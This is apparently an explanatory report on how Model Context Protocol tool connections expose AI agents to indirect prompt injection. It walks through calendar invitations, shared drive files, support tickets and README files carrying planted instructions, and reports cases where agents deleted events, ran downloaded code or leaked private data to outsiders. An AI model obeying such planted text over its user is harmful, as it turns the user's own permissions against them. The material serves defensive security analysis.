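# Model Context Protocol integrations and internal tool marketplaces as an attack surface for AI agents

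## How an agent reads a calendar, a drive or a ticket through MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to other software, such as calendars, cloud drives and ticketing systems. Anthropic published it in November 2024, and by 2026 it had become the common way for an AI system to look up or change something in another program. Every connection carries text back to the AI system, and outsiders can write some of it. A stranger can often send a calendar invitation or open a support ticket, and a few will do so to make the AI system act for them. MCP connections are therefore an attack surface, meaning a set of places where an outsider can try to get into a system. The catalogues from which a company's employees pick their connections are another.

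### Models, context and tool calls

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text to follow it. It retains nothing between runs, so a chat program that seems to remember the user's last question does so by sending the model the whole conversation again each time. The context is all the text the model has when it produces its next output: the instructions of the company that runs the application (the operator), the user's messages, the model's own earlier replies, and anything else the application has added. Markers indicate which part came from whom, and developers train models to give some parts more weight than others. But the context is all one sequence, and the weighting is learned behaviour that no separate program enforces.

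A language model cannot open a calendar on its own. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes a model that suggests steps for the user to carry out by hand. Because the model receives none of the results, it fills in the gaps by inference and can send the work in the wrong direction. With tool calls, the application carries out the steps instead of the user. It lists the available functions in the model's context, and the model calls one by outputting a short structured text with the function's name and arguments. The application recognises this text, runs the function and adds the result to the context, and then the model runs again on the longer text. An agent is a language model that runs in this loop, in which it can call tools and act on what they return.

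The model never touches the calendar itself. It emits text, other software acts on it, and more text comes back.

### Hosts, clients and servers

Without a shared protocol, each application needs its own connector for each service, so ten applications and twenty services need two hundred connectors. If they all use one protocol, thirty programs are enough, one for each application and service. According to the front page of the Model Context Protocol specification, MCP's designers took some of the idea from the Language Server Protocol, an older standard that did the same job for programming languages and code editors.

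The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) distinguishes hosts, servers and clients. An MCP host is the application that runs the model and holds the connections, such as a chat program or a code editor. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to the host through the protocol. The host contains a separate client for each server, and each client exchanges messages only with that server. A calendar server often does little more than translate MCP messages into requests that the calendar software already understands, and translate the answers back.

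A design principle in the same chapter is that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host keeps the history and passes on only what a call needs. The company behind a calendar server therefore cannot read what a drive server returned, unless the model copies some of it into a call to the calendar server. This protects the servers' data from each other but protects the model much less, because the host gathers material from all its clients into one context. Text from the calendar and text from the drive appear there side by side, although the two servers are not connected.

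The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) of server features groups what servers can offer by who controls it. The model controls tools, which are functions it can call when the conversation seems to require them, such as searching a drive or creating an event. The application controls resources, which are data it attaches to the context, such as the contents of a file. The user controls prompts, which are templates picked from a menu or with a typed command. These categories don't indicate who wrote the text. A document contains the same words whether the application attached it as a resource or a tool fetched it, and a tool's result can itself include a resource or a link to one. Tools deserve the most attention because the model decides when to use them, so a document or invitation can enter the context without any person having selected it.

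### One question, message by message

Suppose a user has connected a calendar server to a chat application and asks, "What is on my calendar today?" The server below is invented, but its messages follow *Tools* (2026), the tools chapter of the Model Context Protocol specification as revised on 28 July 2026. MCP uses JSON-RPC, in which one program sends another a structured message with a method name and a number, and the reply repeats the number. For brevity, the requests below omit the `_meta` block, which every request must include to give the protocol version and the client's capabilities.

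The client first asks the server which tools it has, using the method `tools/list`. The server replies:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 11,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "tools": [
      {
        "name": "list_events",
        "description": "List the events in the user's calendar on a given day",
        "inputSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
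            "date": { "type": "string" }
          },
          "required": ["date"]
        }
      }
    ],
    "ttlMs": 300000,
    "cacheScope": "private"
  }
}
```

The host copies the tool's name, its description and the form of its arguments into the model's context. Whoever wrote the server also wrote the description, which the model uses to learn what the tool does and how to call it. This text can reach the model before the user types anything. The `ttlMs` field is a hint about how long the client can reuse the list, here five minutes. The list may change later, and a server can notify its clients when it does.

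At this point the context holds the operator's instructions, the tool descriptions from the connected servers, usually the current date, and the user's question. The model outputs a call to `list_events`. How it does so is a matter between the model and the host, and MCP does not regulate it. The client then puts the call into the protocol's form and sends it to the server:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
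  "id": 12,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "list_events",
    "arguments": { "date": "2026-10-07" }
  }
}
```

Before sending the call, the host may ask the user to approve it. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, and that clients show the arguments first so that data does not leak through them. Here the user would see a tool name and a date, with nothing to object to. The server has not returned anything yet, so the user approves the call without seeing the text it will bring in.

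The server checks the arguments, asks the calendar software for that day's events with the user's credentials, and sends back a tool result:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 12,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "09:30 Team meeting. Organiser: Ana. Notes: agenda is in the shared folder.\n14:00 Product demo. Organiser: sales@vendor.example. Notes: <<AN OUTSIDER'S WORDS ARRIVE HERE>>"
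      }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

Someone at another company typed the notes on the 14:00 event into an invitation. The host places the whole result, including those notes, in the model's context. The model runs again and answers that the user has a team meeting at 09:30 and a product demo at 14:00.

The protocol represents the colleague's note and the vendor's note in the same way, as content of type "text". Optional annotations can give the content's intended audience, priority and time of last modification, but not its author. A server can also return structured data and publish a schema for it, which lets the client check that the notes field contains a string, but the check passes whatever the string contains. The same chapter requires servers to "sanitize tool outputs" and recommends that clients validate results before passing them to the model, but it does not define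 what it would mean to sanitize a sentence of ordinary English.

Errors reach the model by the same route as successful results. If the model requests a date that does not exist, the server returns a result with `isError` set to true and a text explanation, which the client should pass to the model so that it can correct the call. Error messages are therefore another kind of outside text that the model reads to decide what to do next.

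A cloud drive or a ticketing system works in the same way. To answer a question about a contract, the model might call a search tool, receive a list of files with their identifiers, and then pass one of those identifiers to a reading tool, which brings the file's text into the context. With a support ticket, the result would typically contain the customer's description of the problem and the comments beneath it. MCP's designers intend for one call to depend on the result of another. Since the July revision, the protocol keeps no session between calls, so a server that needs to link two of them, such as for a shopping basket, returns an identifier that the model has to include in the next call. A host therefore cannot solve the problem of outsiders' words by having the model disregard whatever tools return, because an agent that took no direction from tool results could not find the file.

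### Local and remote servers

The calendar server in the example could run on the user's computer or somewhere else. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) of transports, the host starts a local server as a subprocess on the user's machine and exchanges lines of text with it through standard input and output. A remote server runs as an independent process that can handle many clients, and under the protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) it receives each message as a separate HTTP request to a single web address. The messages mean the same in both cases. "Local" describes only where the server runs. A local calendar server may do nothing but query a calendar in the cloud, in which case its results contain the same invitations from strangers that a remote server's would.

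A local server normally runs under the user's account on the computer and, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, may have direct access to the user's system. It takes its credentials for outside services from its environment, such as an access key the user has stored in the server's settings. Unless someone has restricted its access, a calendar server on a laptop can probably read a good deal besides the calendar.

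A remote server has no such access to the machine. In the usual arrangement, described in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the user approves the connection in a browser, an authorization server issues an access token, and the client attaches the token to every request. The token's scopes limit what the client can do, for example allowing it to read files but not write them. The MCP server must refuse tokens meant for other services, and it must not pass the client's token on to another service. If the calendar belongs to another company, the server therefore needs a second credential for that company's software, which it obtains with the user's consent. Authorization is optional in MCP, however, so a remote server that requires no token can still conform to the specification.

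With either kind of server, the agent usually works with the user's permissions. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now oversees the protocol, calls the user the "resource owner", the person whose calendar or bank account is involved and on whose behalf everything happens. Some clients instead act under their own identity, with whatever permissions the company has given that account. In both cases, credentials determine who can request the calendar's contents. The vendor who sent the invitation needs no credentials for the agent, because the calendar accepted the invitation under its ordinary rules and the agent fetches it with the user's valid token.

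### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means getting text into a model's context that the model follows as an instruction, against the wishes of the people it is supposed to work for. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types to the model, as when a customer tries to get a shop's chatbot to ignore its operator's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read, so that the agent obeys the attacker instead of its user. The attacker needs no access to the conversation and may never learn which agent read the text.

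The idea of indirect prompt injection goes back to *Not what you've signed up for*, by Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023). They built test applications on OpenAI's GPT-4 and also tried their attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the web page a user had open. They found that text on the page could redirect the assistant, and explained that an application blurs the line between data and instructions when it feeds retrieved text to a model. MCP came later and increased the number of places such text can come from. In 2023 the typical source was a web page, but an agent with a handful of MCP servers also reads mail, tickets, shared documents and invitations.

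Untrusted text here means text that someone other than the agent's user or operator could have written or altered. A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders therefore holds untrusted text even if nobody has ever planted anything in it, and the note from the colleague Ana counts as well. An entry point is a tool through which untrusted text can reach the model's context. The tool `list_events` is an entry point even if its code has no faults and its author is honest.

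### From Anthropic's release to a shared standard

The first revision of the Model Context Protocol (2024) specification already had tools, resources and prompts. McCaffrey (2026), in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, writes that Anthropic released the protocol as open source in November 2024 and that adoption was rapid. Other large developers adopted it and began to shape it. Google's *scaling ai agent infrastructure with the mcp stateless updates* describes how Google, Hugging Face and others founded a working group on how MCP messages travel. In December 2025, the date given in *MCP in 2026*, a guide for people who build MCP servers, the protocol passed to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic, Block and OpenAI had founded.

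The protocol's fifth revision was released on 28 July 2026. That day, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits above 400 million, a fourfold increase within the year, while the project's own announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), put them close to half a billion. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly. The announcement also reports that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries in a month at Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software. That figure is more telling, though it is one company's own.

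The July revision tightened the rules for logging in and removed the opening handshake and session that earlier versions required (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). Descriptions of MCP from 2025 therefore show an extra exchange before the list of tools. The vendor's words still reach the model by the same path.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification contains safeguards, but words such as "must" and "should" have their formal meaning in it only when capitalised. The rule that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool" is in lower case on the front page, at least in the draft for the July revision, so it lacks that formal meaning. In the chapter on tools, a human SHOULD be able to refuse a call, which is a recommendation that a developer may set aside for good reason. A server could not easily tell whether a host had followed it, because the `tools/call`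 message looks the same whether or not a person approved the call. According to the front page, MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", and the job falls to whoever builds the hosts and servers.

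## Why any tool that carries untrusted text is a potential entry point

In the calendar example, a vendor's note reached the model and did no harm. A note written to steer the agent would arrive by the same route. The case for treating every such route as a way in has four premises:

1. A tool's result enters the same context as the user's instructions.
2. Nothing in that context reliably makes the model treat a passage as data only, meaning something to report on but not to obey.
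3. Someone outside the circle of trust, which here contains only the agent's user and operator, can write text that the tool returns.
4. The agent can do something harmful if it obeys that text.

A tool that meets premises 1 to 3 is an entry point. Premise 4 concerns what else the agent can do, which determines whether the entry point is dangerous. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) makes a similar distinction, using two terms from the analysis of ordinary software. An attacker needs a "source", a way to influence the system, and a "sink", a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. A calendar that accepts invitations from strangers is a source, and a tool that sends mail is a sink.

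Each premise faces a reasonable objection, and the objection to premise 1 does exempt some tools.

### Results reduced to fixed fields

A tool that returns only a number, a date or one value from a fixed list is not an entry point, because its results cannot carry instructions for the model to follow. For example, someone who tampers with a weather station can make a tool that returns only the temperature report 35 degrees in January, and an agent that controls the heating may act on that. But they cannot use the temperature to make the agent forward the user's mail.

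The exemption lasts only as long as a program enforces the numbers-only format. Many weather tools also return a place name or a storm warning, and a failed call may return an error message in words. If the server copies that message from another company's service, an outsider wrote it. The server or host has to reject everything that isn't a number, including error messages.

Even a calendar title of a few words is a potential entry point. A length limit makes the attacker's work harder, but an English command can be three or four words long. Fortune (2025) reports that after OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, several researchers showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could manipulate the browser's agent. A short title can also direct the agent to longer text, such as the notes on the same event.

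Checking the text does not remove the risk either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, recommends rejecting inputs that fail explicit criteria instead of trying to clean them. It adds that an input can pass every check and still carry instructions in its content or formatting. Fixed fields keep out commands but not false data, which the paper warns can misdirect an agent through the arguments it gives its tools, even when the agent follows no outside instruction. The heating agent is an example.

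Agents call many tools specifically to read the text they return. A support agent, for example, has to know what the customer wrote. Something must read the complaint to assign it a category and a level of urgency, and if a language model does this, the untrusted text still reaches a model. Some designs give this job to a separate model that has no tools.

### SQL injection and the missing remedy

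Security engineers have solved a similar problem before. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a web shop looks up customers by the name they type into a form. A careless program pastes the name into an SQL command and sends the whole string to the database. If the customer has typed SQL instead of a name, the database executes it. Attackers have used this trick, called SQL injection, for nearly thirty years.

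A parameterised query prevents SQL injection. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the customer's name, and the database parses the command before the placeholder is filled. The program sends the name separately as a value, so whatever the customer typed, the database only compares it with the names it has stored.

Language models have nothing like this. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (8 December 2025). A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the tokens so far, and inside it "there is only ever 'next token'". A host therefore cannot ensure that the model treats a piece of text only as data. It can put markers around the text and add a warning, but the model processes these as more tokens. *A Lifecycle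 and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends such markers as good engineering but says they create no hard security boundary.

David C concludes that nobody may ever be able to stop prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries stop SQL injection. He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable". He therefore advises them to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to leave the model out of systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

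Teaching slides from UT Austin nevertheless put SQL injection and prompt injection in one old class of bugs. Both attacks get a system to execute what its designer meant as data. David C agrees that they are similar, but he worries that a web developer who knows how to fix SQL injection will assume that prompt injection has a fix too.

An agent also differs from a database in that it has to take some direction from tool results, while a database never needs to take a suggestion from a customer's name. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that a rule against following any instruction found in data would stop an agent from learning how to use a piece of software from a web page, or from following a link there. A better rule would need a way to identify new instructions in the data and determine which ones the agent may follow. No one has yet written such a rule in a form that a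 program could enforce.

### Models trained to rank instructions

Developers train models to weight instructions by ranking their sources. In the usual ranking, which *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) traces to 2024 work by Wallace and colleagues, the operator's instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything in a tool result. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one. Under this scheme, prompt injection occurs when a tool result wrongly overrides the user. If a model always followed the ranking, premise 2 would be false.

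Training does help agents resist prompt injection. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection*, most of the attacks on ChatGPT that OpenAI knows of fail because training has taught the agent to refuse. OpenAI is describing its own products, but there is no good reason to doubt that the improvement is real.

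Training produces a tendency, while premise 2 is about reliability. IHEval, a test from 2025, gave models conflicting instructions from the operator, the user, earlier conversation and tool results. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that performance dropped sharply when the sources conflicted, and that stating their ranking in the prompt barely helped. The models were older, and *IH-Benchmark* (2026) notes that IHEval supplied the tool calls and results in advance, so it did not test agents choosing their own actions. Training on more attacks can also leave agents easier to hijack, as in a case Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*.

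A low failure rate also protects less against attackers than against accidents. If a model mishandles one odd sentence in a thousand, ordinary users will rarely trigger the failure, but an attacker can try a thousand sentences and keep the one that works. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) warns that when the separation of instructions from data is only probabilistic, attackers can automate the search for inputs that break it.

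And the ranking applies only where instructions conflict. An attacker can write the planted text as one more step in the task the user requested, so that the model detects no conflict to resolve. In OpenAI's experience, the most effective attacks have increasingly taken this form. Early attacks could be as crude as editing a Wikipedia article to include instructions for visiting AI systems, while later ones resemble the messages scammers use to deceive office workers. Filters that classify inputs as malicious or harmless usually miss these later attacks, because recognising such a message is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the facts needed to check it.

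Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove that no amount of training can close the gap. Inside a model, each token becomes a list of numbers, and the same token becomes the same list whoever wrote it. Suppose that someone examines these internal numbers and has to guess whether they came from a trusted or an untrusted source, with each equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is

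$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - TV)$$

Here TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the two sources never produce the same numbers and 0 if they produce them equally often. With a distance of 0.9, even the best possible guesser is wrong 5% of the time. Some overlap is certain for single tokens, since operators and strangers use the same words. In three models' vocabularies, 62% to 82% of the tokens in a collection of operators' instructions also occurred in ordinary users' messages. Deeper in the model, where each token's numbers also reflect the surrounding text, Pant and colleagues have to assume the overlap. They then argue that good behaviour in training doesn't guarantee good behaviour on wordings left out of it, because training covers a finite number of wordings and an attacker can keep rewording a text indefinitely.

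The result from Pant and colleagues is weaker than the word "impossible" in the abstract suggests. It shows that training gives no guarantee, but not that every model can be defeated by some wording. In their own trial, two small models refused all five attacks. Their standard is also an odd fit for the problem. It requires an agent's decisions about tools to depend on what outside text means and not on how it is encoded, so an agent that obeyed every planted instruction, however worded, would meet it. The proof is most useful for pointing to the designs it doesn't cover, such as a separate program that decides which tool calls may go ahead, because those don't depend on the model telling sources of text apart.

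OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published two weeks after the British article, says that prompt injection, much like scams and social engineering on the web, is "unlikely to ever ...", and that the nature of the problem makes deterministic guarantees "challenging". The Decoder objected that people can learn to spot scams, whereas OpenAI is responsible for fixing a flaw in its agent, so the comparison shifts some of the responsibility to users. That complaint is fair, but it doesn't refute the forecast. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* reports that Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, still called the problem unsolved at a security conference in June 2026. All of these are predictions or judgements about the present kind of model, and a different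 architecture could overturn them.

### Systems closed to outsiders

Premise 3 can apply even when a company's agents read only internal systems that strangers cannot log in to, because outsiders' text often gets into those systems without a login. Ticketing systems take in messages from customers, and employees paste customers' emails into internal documents, where the text then appears under an employee's name.

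Even a wiki that only employees can see and edit can be an entry point. Suppose a warehouse worker is not allowed to read the finance director's mail, but the director's agent can read it and also consults the wiki. If the worker plants an instruction on a page that the agent will open, the agent may use the director's permissions on the worker's behalf. This is another case of the confused deputy, with a colleague as the attacker. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, lists insiders among the likely adversaries and describes an attacker who places a malicious document in a company's knowledge base.

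The wiki is an entry point because people other than the agent's user and operator can write in it. It is less worrying than a public ticket form because the company knows every possible author by name and the wiki probably keeps a history of edits. But an outsider who steals an employee's password can write there too, and the edits will then appear under that employee's name. A company may reasonably accept this risk, but it should do so knowingly. A notes file that only the user can write to is not an entry point until the user pastes in text from elsewhere.

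### Agents that can only read

An agent with no tools for sending, deleting or paying can still satisfy premise 4, because reading often involves sending data. A search tool passes the agent's query to whoever runs the search service, and opening a web page sends its address to the server that hosts it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which text in a document or website planted an instruction in the app's memory. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker by loading an image from a web address that contained the user's words, which required no tool for sending messages. Gaire and colleagues also describe cases in which an attacker uses an agent's read-only access to trigger an action that changes something. Tool labels therefore can't establish that an agent only reads, because that depends on everything connected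 to it.

Even an agent that can only show its user a summary can cause harm if the user acts on a manipulated one. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs against the requirements of a job. One candidate hides an instruction in the CV to approve it. If the model obeys, the recruiter invites the wrong person, even though no data leaves the company.

Candidates could always lie in a CV, but a planted instruction can make the lie more convincing. A recruiter who reads a boast in a CV knows who wrote it and can discount it, whereas the same boast returned as the system's score looks like an independent judgement. If the agent reads several CVs together, the planted text might also change what it says about other candidates. A summarising agent can therefore meet premise 4, and the harm depends on what people do with its summaries. The harm could be serious if an engineer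 relies on a summary to choose which command to run during an outage, but there is little harm if nobody acts on the summary.

### Entry point, vulnerability and working attack

Entry points, vulnerabilities and working attacks are different things, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Identifying an entry point only requires knowing who can write what a tool returns. Here, a vulnerability means a specific flaw that someone can fix, such as a missing check in a server's code or a permission that is too broad. A working attack is a specific text that gets a particular agent, with its own set of tools, to do what the attacker wants at least some of the time.

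Anthropic's own MCP server for Git, the system programmers use to keep the history of their code, has tools that return README files and bug descriptions. Strangers can write that text, so these tools are entry points. Techzine reports that the security company Cyata found three vulnerabilities in the server. One tool could set up a code repository anywhere on the computer, a second flaw let requests reach repositories outside the permitted list, and a third passed unchecked arguments to Git's command line. Text in a README could steer the agent into using these flaws together, which would let an attacker read, delete or overwrite files without logging in. Anthropic fixed the vulnerabilities in December 2025 and removed the first tool, but agents still read README files written by strangers.

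Researchers at Radware found that an email could also make ChatGPT leak data once a user had connected it to an email account, as TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reports. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025, but incoming mail remains an entry point for any agent that reads it. An attack may not need a flaw in a server, because planted text could lead an agent to send the wrong thing through a legitimate mail tool while every program works as its author intended.

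These distinctions affect what counts as evidence. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Chinese technology company Tencent, notes that an auditor can find a flaw in a server by analysing its code, but can find out whether an agent will follow hidden instructions only by interacting with it. A list of entry points can therefore come from documentation and a few questions to the people who run each system, but claiming that an attack works requires running it.

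Any tool that can return an outsider's free text to the model is a potential entry point, even if the vendor is honest, the server is on the company's own network, the field is short or the model is well trained. The claim excludes tools such as a thermometer or a private notes file, which don't return outsiders' text. It would be false if a tool could put a stranger's sentences in the same context as the user's request with a guarantee that the model wouldn't act on them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes most current attempts to keep such text separate from instructions as best-effort heuristics.

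A tool is a potential entry point if an attacker could use it to get text to an agent. Someone may never have planted anything there, and a given model might ignore it if they did. According to SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, the best-known cases are still mostly researchers' demonstrations, but it also cites a Google study that found malicious attempts on public web pages rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. A company that counts forty entry points among its fifty tools knows where outsiders' text gets in, but it still has to find out what its agents would do with that text.

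## Who can write the text that agents read in calendars, drives, tickets and logs

The requirements for an outsider to put text into a calendar, shared drive, support desk or error log vary widely. Sometimes an email address is enough, and sometimes the person whose agent will read the text has to click something first. The calendar or ticketing software sets these requirements, and the MCP server usually passes on whatever the software has accepted. A company can therefore read every line of a server's code and still not know who writes the text it returns. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) makes the same point: "An audited connector isn't the same as audited data."

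### Calendars

Google Calendar has three settings for incoming invitations, according to Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar*. Under "From everyone", any invitation sent directly to the user's address goes onto the calendar without the user having to accept it. Under "Only if the sender is known", this happens only if the sender is in the user's contacts, belongs to the same organisation or has dealt with the user before, and other invitations arrive as emails. The strictest setting keeps every event off the calendar until the user responds to the email.

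Published accounts differ on Google Calendar's default setting for adding invitations, so a company has to look up its own. TheNote's *New admin controls for adding invitations to Google Calendar*, a summary of a Google announcement from August 2026, gives the default as "From everyone". Calendly's *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, which the scheduling company updated in September, says that Google Calendar by default adds events only from people the user has dealt with before. The two may be describing different things, because Google's August change lets administrators decide which of the three options employees can choose, and "From everyone" could mean only that the administrator has ruled none of them out. Brown University replaced its "From everyone" default with the known-sender setting because scammers and unsolicited vendors could put events directly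 on people's calendars.

Administrators could already set a default for the whole organisation or for one department, as Google's *Automatically add events to calendars* explains, but employees could override it. The new control prevents this. A stricter setting applies only to future invitations, so an event that someone planted last month stays on the calendar.

The known-sender setting also offers limited protection. A vendor who has exchanged one email with an employee may count as known. When the setting keeps an invitation off the calendar, Google still delivers it to the inbox, where an agent that also reads mail will find the same text. Google also lets people with access to a shared calendar see invitations its owner hasn't answered, unless the owner turns this off. An agent using an assistant's access to a manager's calendar might therefore read an invitation that the manager has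 never seen there.

The most thoroughly documented calendar attack needed only an instruction in an event's title. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested it on Google's assistant Gemini, using their own accounts. Gemini had a central model, the orchestrator, which handed jobs to separate agents for the calendar, mail, home appliances and other tasks. Google had designed the system so that these agents could not start one another or see one another's context, but the orchestrator received each agent's output. When the user asked about upcoming events, the calendar agent's output included the planted title. The orchestrator followed the instruction when the user next said something. In different trials it deleted an event, switched on a boiler, opened the windows in a flat and streamed video of the user over Zoom.

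Nassi and colleagues rate nearly all of their 14 attack scenarios "very likely", a phrase that needs some unpacking. They score six factors from 0 to 3 and take the average. The attacker needs only a laptop (3), a computing graduate's skills (2), no particular moment (3), the target's email address (2) and less than a day of preparation (3), and the user has to do something ordinary, such as asking about meetings (2). This gives

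$$\frac{3+2+3+2+3+2}{6} = 2.5$$

and anything from 2.4 upwards counts as very likely. None of the six factors measures how often Gemini obeyed. The rating shows that the attack is cheap to attempt, which matters, since an attacker can send the same invitation to a thousand people. It doesn't show how many of those invitations would work. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which analyses the Zoom attack, notes that the planted title can take effect whenever the user asks about events but that this isn't guaranteed.

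The researchers told Google about the attacks in February 2025. By the end of June, Google had added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers that look for planted instructions. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had filmed the attacks against the live product. Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risk, and estimate that mitigations could reduce the risk to between very low and medium.

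In January 2026 the security company Miggo reported another attack, in which its researchers planted text in the description of a calendar event. Gemini reads that description along with the event's title, time and attendees, according to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026). Miggo's head of research, Liad Eliyahu, quoted in Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026), traces the attack to the way Gemini automatically takes in and interprets event data to be helpful. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reports that the attack created a new calendar event, which leaked summaries of the victim's private meetings to the attacker.

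Miggo's attack used the calendar as both the entry point and the exit, meaning a tool or channel through which an agent can send data to someone outside the organisation. Creating an event sends a message to anyone else who can read it, though few people would think of it that way. Google has since mitigated the flaw. Miggo published its finding about seven months after Google's statement on the earlier attacks, which suggests that the new classifiers didn't catch every wording.

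Neither of these attacks went through an MCP server, because Gemini reaches Google Calendar through Google's own integration. On 9 February 2026, the browser security company LayerX published an attack that did use one. It targeted Claude Desktop, Anthropic's application for personal computers, and the extensions users can add to it, which are MCP servers packaged for one-click installation. According to LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, these extensions run with full privileges on the user's computer, without a sandbox to limit what they can access.

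LayerX connected Claude to Google Calendar and to Desktop Commander, an extension that can run commands on the computer. The tester asked Claude to check the latest events and take care of them. One event contained instructions, in plain words, to download and run some code, and Claude followed them without asking for confirmation. LayerX rated the flaw 10 out of 10 on the standard severity scale and said it affected more than 10,000 users.

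Both numbers need qualifying. The attack works only if the user has installed both an extension that reads the calendar and one that runs commands, and LayerX doesn't say how many of the 10,000 had both. The request to "take care of" events also asked the agent to act on what it found in the calendar, so the planted steps did not clearly conflict with the user's wishes, and a model trained to rank instructions had little basis for rejecting them. LayerX reports no trial with a narrower request, such as a question about the day's meetings. Still, people do make requests this vague, and they will probably make them more often as assistants improve.

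Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that Anthropic declined to fix the flaw. CSO Online's *Anthropic's DXT poses "critical RCE vulnerability" by running with full system privileges* (2026) found that nobody, including Anthropic, disputed the facts. The disagreement was about whether AI developers must ship a secure product or each company's security chief must configure it. In its May account of its products, Anthropic treats local MCP servers like any other software a user might install and leaves administrators to decide which ones to allow. This position is consistent, and it makes the customer responsible for noticing that an agent can both read a calendar and run commands. Block, the payments company, found the same weakness when it tested its own agent with calendar invitations.

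### Files shared from outside

In Google Drive, anyone who knows a user's email address can normally share a file with them. The file appears under "Shared with me" without the user accepting it, and Drive's search covers it along with the user's own files. An agent that searches the drive can therefore find a stranger's document. The agent reads file names as well as contents, and Nassi and colleagues list file names among the places where attackers can plant text, so even a tool that only lists recent files is an entry point.

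Restricting the agent to files the company owns gives only limited protection, because a file's owner may not have written all of its text. A contractor may have permission to edit the project plan, or an old link may let anyone who has it add comments.

A shared document is still harder to use in an attack than a calendar invitation. An attacker who dates an event for tomorrow can be fairly confident that an agent will read it, since people ask about the next day's events every day. A planted document has to turn up in a search among thousands of others. Nassi and colleagues count shared documents as one of their three routes into Gemini, but the demonstrations of context poisoning they describe, on which the other attacks build, all began with the title of an invitation. On their own scale, a request for recent Google Docs scores only 1 point for user interaction, because people make it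 less often. That score lowers the average to about 2.33, which is "likely" rather than "very likely", although they give all three routes the same rating.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, operates in a folder that the user selects. According to Anthropic, someone outside the company showed that a malicious file in this folder could make Claude read the other files there and upload them to the attacker's Anthropic account, using an access key supplied in the file. A filter on outgoing traffic allowed the upload because it went to an Anthropic address, which Cowork must contact to work. Anthropic fixed this by having a program inside Cowork's virtual machine reject any request that doesn't carry the session's own token.

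The folder was on the user's computer, but many people sync such folders with a cloud drive. If the folder is shared, anyone who can add files to it can give the agent text to read, even without access to the computer.

### Support tickets and public issues

Support tickets can contain text from people the company doesn't know. When a customer fills in a form or emails the support address, the software opens a ticket, and usually nobody has to approve it before it appears in the queue. The AI agent then reads the subject, description and comments.

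In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks demonstrated an attack on Jira Service Management, Atlassian's support desk software. An outsider submitted a ticket with planted instructions. When a support engineer used an agent to process the ticket through Atlassian's MCP server, the agent followed the instructions with the engineer's permissions, fetched internal data and wrote it into the ticket, where the outsider could read it. The outsider never logged in to any internal system. As in Miggo's attack on Gemini, the instructions came in and the data went out through the same system. This is hard to avoid in a support desk, because it has to accept messages from strangers and reply to them.

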